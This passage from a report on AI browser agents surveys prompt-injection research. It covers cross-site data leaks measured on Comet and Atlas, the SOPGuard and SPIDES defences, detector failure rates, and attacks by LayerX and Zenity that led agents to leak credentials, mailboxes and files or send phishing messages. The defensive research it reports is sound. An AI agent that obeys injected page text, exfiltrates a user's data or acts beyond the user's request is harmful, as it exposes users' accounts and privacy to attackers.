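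Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site on a fixed list, and the model cannot read saved passwords directly. A classifier checks each page for injections while the planner works. Google tests the system with automated attacks and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches. Parker gives no attack success rate, so outsiders cannot compare Gemini's with Claude's.

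In the Washington tests, a few weeks after Google published the design, Chrome with Gemini read the frame from the other site. The gate may have classed the frame as relevant because the user had asked about the page. Or the limits may not have applied to a simple question in the chat panel, or the version Google had released, which kept only one list of sites, may not yet have filtered frames. Roesner and Kohlbrenner were concerned more generally that they could not tell how Chrome determines that a site is relevant, or how well that method would withstand malicious input.

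### Comet and Atlas in the SOPGuard experiment

Google's gate controls which sites an agent can visit, while Wang and colleagues designed SOPGuard to control what data it moves between sites. They first measured how often agents sent private data to the wrong site.

In each test, the user had the agent do something with private information on one site, such as a bank or a pharmacy. The user then asked for a harmless task on a second site, where an attacker had planted instructions to write that information into the page. The agent still had the information in its context, so it did not have to return to the first site. The researchers paired ten kinds of private sites with five kinds of public sites. They ran Comet and Atlas by hand, three times for each pair, and counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted.

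Across the published results, Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on which of three models it used. Three runs per pair of sites are too few to compare the pairs, and the pages were artificial copies. The overall rates are still high for injections that the researchers wrote by hand and did not revise after each failure. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on the copy of Google Forms, but in only 12 of 30 on the copy of GitHub. Filling in a form involves supplying information, which probably made the attacker's request seem like part of the task.

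In the Washington study, Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found the conditions for cross-site theft in Comet but no working injection. A few months later, Wang and colleagues found injections that made Comet carry private data from one site to another, though through its context rather than a frame.

The researchers also tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser, without an attacker. They put a private page in a frame and had the user ask the agent to write a summary of everything visible into a text box on the outer page. The agent copied private text across sites every time, but never did so when it visited the two pages one after the other with no injection present.

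### What SOPGuard checks, and what it costs

SOPGuard's labels show which sites each piece of text came from. Let O(x) be the set of origins that contributed to a text x, and let o(w) be the origin of the page where the agent is about to write it. SOPGuard pauses the agent and asks the user if

∃ o ∈ O(x) such that o ≠ o(w)

The user gets a warning if any of the text comes from a site other than the one it is being typed into. For example, if the agent reads a name on the supermarket's site and starts typing it under the soup recipe, the warning names both sites.

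O(x) is difficult to work out because an agent that has visited ten sites might draw on only one of them for its next sentence. Labelling everything with all ten would be safe but would trigger a warning at almost every step. SOPGuard therefore prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier items it used. To check the resulting labels, the researchers had people work out the correct ones, then divided the number of labels in both sets by the number in either set, so a perfect match scores 1. The two larger models scored at least 0.955 on average, even with ten sites.

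With SOPGuard, BrowserOS committed no violations in the benchmark and ran only 2% to 6% slower. The researchers found no measurable loss in the number of tasks the agent completed.

The count of zero violations excludes transfers that the user approves. It shows that SOPGuard interrupted the agent each time it should have, but not that a busy person would have pressed "Deny". Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite years of research in which people overlooked security warnings or grew tired of them. Because a language model also does the labelling, an attacker could try to mislead it, and a missing label would let the text through without a warning.

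Wang and colleagues compared this with scanning the destination page for injections. BrowseSafe, Perplexity's detector, missed between 41% and 64% of the malicious pages, depending on the kind of site, and flagged 7% to 39% of clean ones. In Perplexity's own test, it had missed about 16% and flagged about 1%. Lasso Security, which also got past BrowseSafe by encoding the injected text, writes that Perplexity uses the detector in Comet. Another detector, WebSentinel, missed almost no malicious pages but raised false alarms on up to 44% of clean ones, too many for a browser to block without losing users.

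### Leaks that stay on one site

A rule that restricts data moving between sites cannot stop a theft within one site. Suppose the supermarket publishes customer reviews. An attacker could plant a review containing an instruction for the agent to post the user's home address in a new review. The address and the review have the same origin, so neither the same-origin policy nor SOPGuard would block the post.

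Trail of Bits carried out a similar attack on Instagram and published an account of it in January 2026. The attacker sent the victim a direct message. When the victim asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other conversations and sent them to the attacker. If the agent could type on the page, it could send them through Instagram's own chat.

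Trail of Bits left the products unnamed after the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so users cannot tell whether theirs was among them, and outsiders cannot check whether the companies have fixed the problem. The firm also found that many agentic browsers ran versions of Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, that were weeks or months behind on security patches. On such a browser, an injection could lead the agent to a page that attacks the browser itself.

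Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, object to SOPGuard mainly because it leaves a gap within a single site. They built 28 linked test websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, some of which never left the site where they began. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. Whenever the model had read untrusted text, the researchers let the attacker dictate its output, to measure what a defence guarantees without any resistance from the model. The rates therefore do not estimate how often a real attack would work.

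Their own system blocked every attack under the same assumption and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. It hides private or untrusted parts of a page from the agent until the agent needs them, and tracks what the agent has seen. Unlike SOPGuard, it can distinguish a private address from a public review on the same site, and it can allow approved transfers between sites without asking.

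SPIDES relies on the website to supply the labels. On a site the user trusts, it treats anything without a label as trustworthy and public. If the supermarket forgot to label its customer reviews, SPIDES would treat the planted one as the supermarket's own text. A browser company could add SOPGuard by itself, but SPIDES needs many website owners to label their content carefully for a browser most of their visitors don't use.

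### LayerX's game and Zenity's attacks

Two security firms published broader but less systematic tests in the summer of 2026. Both sell protection for this kind of software, and neither gave success rates. The table compares the companies' responses.

| Product | LayerX, June 2026 | Zenity, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Fixed, according to LayerX | Risk acknowledged, no patch |
| Claude in Chrome | Patch failed | Reports classed as "informative" |
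| Perplexity Comet | Report closed without action | Access to local files fixed after several bypasses |
| Chrome with Gemini | Not tested | All findings patched |
| Edge with Copilot | Not tested | Not all findings patched |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | No response | Not tested |

LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, and the user asked the agent to play. Once the agent had accepted that normal rules did not apply, the game directed it to copy login details from a harmless test file in the user's GitHub account. All six agents handed the details over. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the results on 24 June, but LayerX had sent most of its reports to the companies the previous October. The test is therefore poor evidence of the state of these products in June, but better evidence of how the companies responded,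 because Perplexity and three smaller firms had had about eight months to act.

Zenity presented its research on five browsers at the Black Hat conference on 5 August. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the best protected browser the firm had tested, but a comment on the social network X still made the browser's agent send phishing messages to everyone in the user's WhatsApp contacts. The user had asked it only to sign up for a newsletter. Atlas had checks for malicious pages, injections and sensitive sites, and an instruction to ask before sending a message. All four defences relied on a model's judgement, and Zenity worded its attack to get past each of them.

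Unlike the other defences, the ban on pressing Amazon's final purchase button was written into the browser's code. Zenity spent days trying to get past it without success, then had Amazon's own assistant place the order. The ban worked where the other defences had failed, but it covered only that button, not other ways of making a purchase. Zenity reported both attacks on 11 January. OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February and retired Atlas four days after the talk.

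Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome started with an email. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, a user who asked for a summary of recent messages could lose the contents of the mailbox and give the attacker access to every file in Google Drive. Zenity also took over accounts on other services by having Claude read emailed verification codes, much as Brave had done with Comet a year earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had not found a working injection of this kind for Claude. Zenity reported the attack in December 2025 and January 2026, and in August SecurityWeek described it as unpatched. By then Anthropic had newer models and safeguards that blocked every attack in its own browser test. Nobody seems to have published a test of Zenity's email against them.

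CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* describes attacks on Gemini, Edge and Comet that reached developer tools on the user's computer and could have given an attacker control of it. Copilot had been unable to type or click in the Washington tests, so Zenity presumably used a newer version or a different mode. CTech adds that some of the companies issued fixes, while others considered the behaviour intended. In *PleaseFix*, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) partly agrees with the second group. He calls these powers "design choices, not vulnerabilities", but means that the companies chose badly.

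### Attempts on live websites and confirmed losses

All the attacks described so far in this section were demonstrations, which are easy to miscount as harm. For example, OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-written summary that describes the flaws Zenity presented as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". The event behind the entry was a conference talk, so counting victims from such entries would give too high a number.

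There is good evidence that people attempt injections outside the laboratory. Google found real examples in Common Crawl, Perplexity's researchers found them in pages collected for their larger benchmark, and Microsoft found them in its study of "Summarize with AI" buttons. None of the three reported how many agents followed the injected instructions or what any user lost.

The clearest criminal case in this material involved AI agents but not browsers. Zenity (2026) describes attackers who copied popular "skills", packages of instructions that people install to teach an agent a task. The copies behaved normally until they had built up a good record. The attackers then added instructions to search developers' computers for passwords and access keys and send them out. The affected family of skills had well over a million installations before Vercel and GitHub removed the listings, but Zenity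 does not say how many people's credentials the attackers obtained.

There seems to be no published case of an identified AI browser user losing money or data to an indirect prompt injection. Criminals may have had little need for the method while ordinary phishing still works. But such a theft would also be hard to recognise, because the bank or mail provider would see the user's own cookies coming from the user's own computer, and the user would see a summary of a web page. The companies that run the agents have records that could show whether such thefts have happened, but they have published very little from them.
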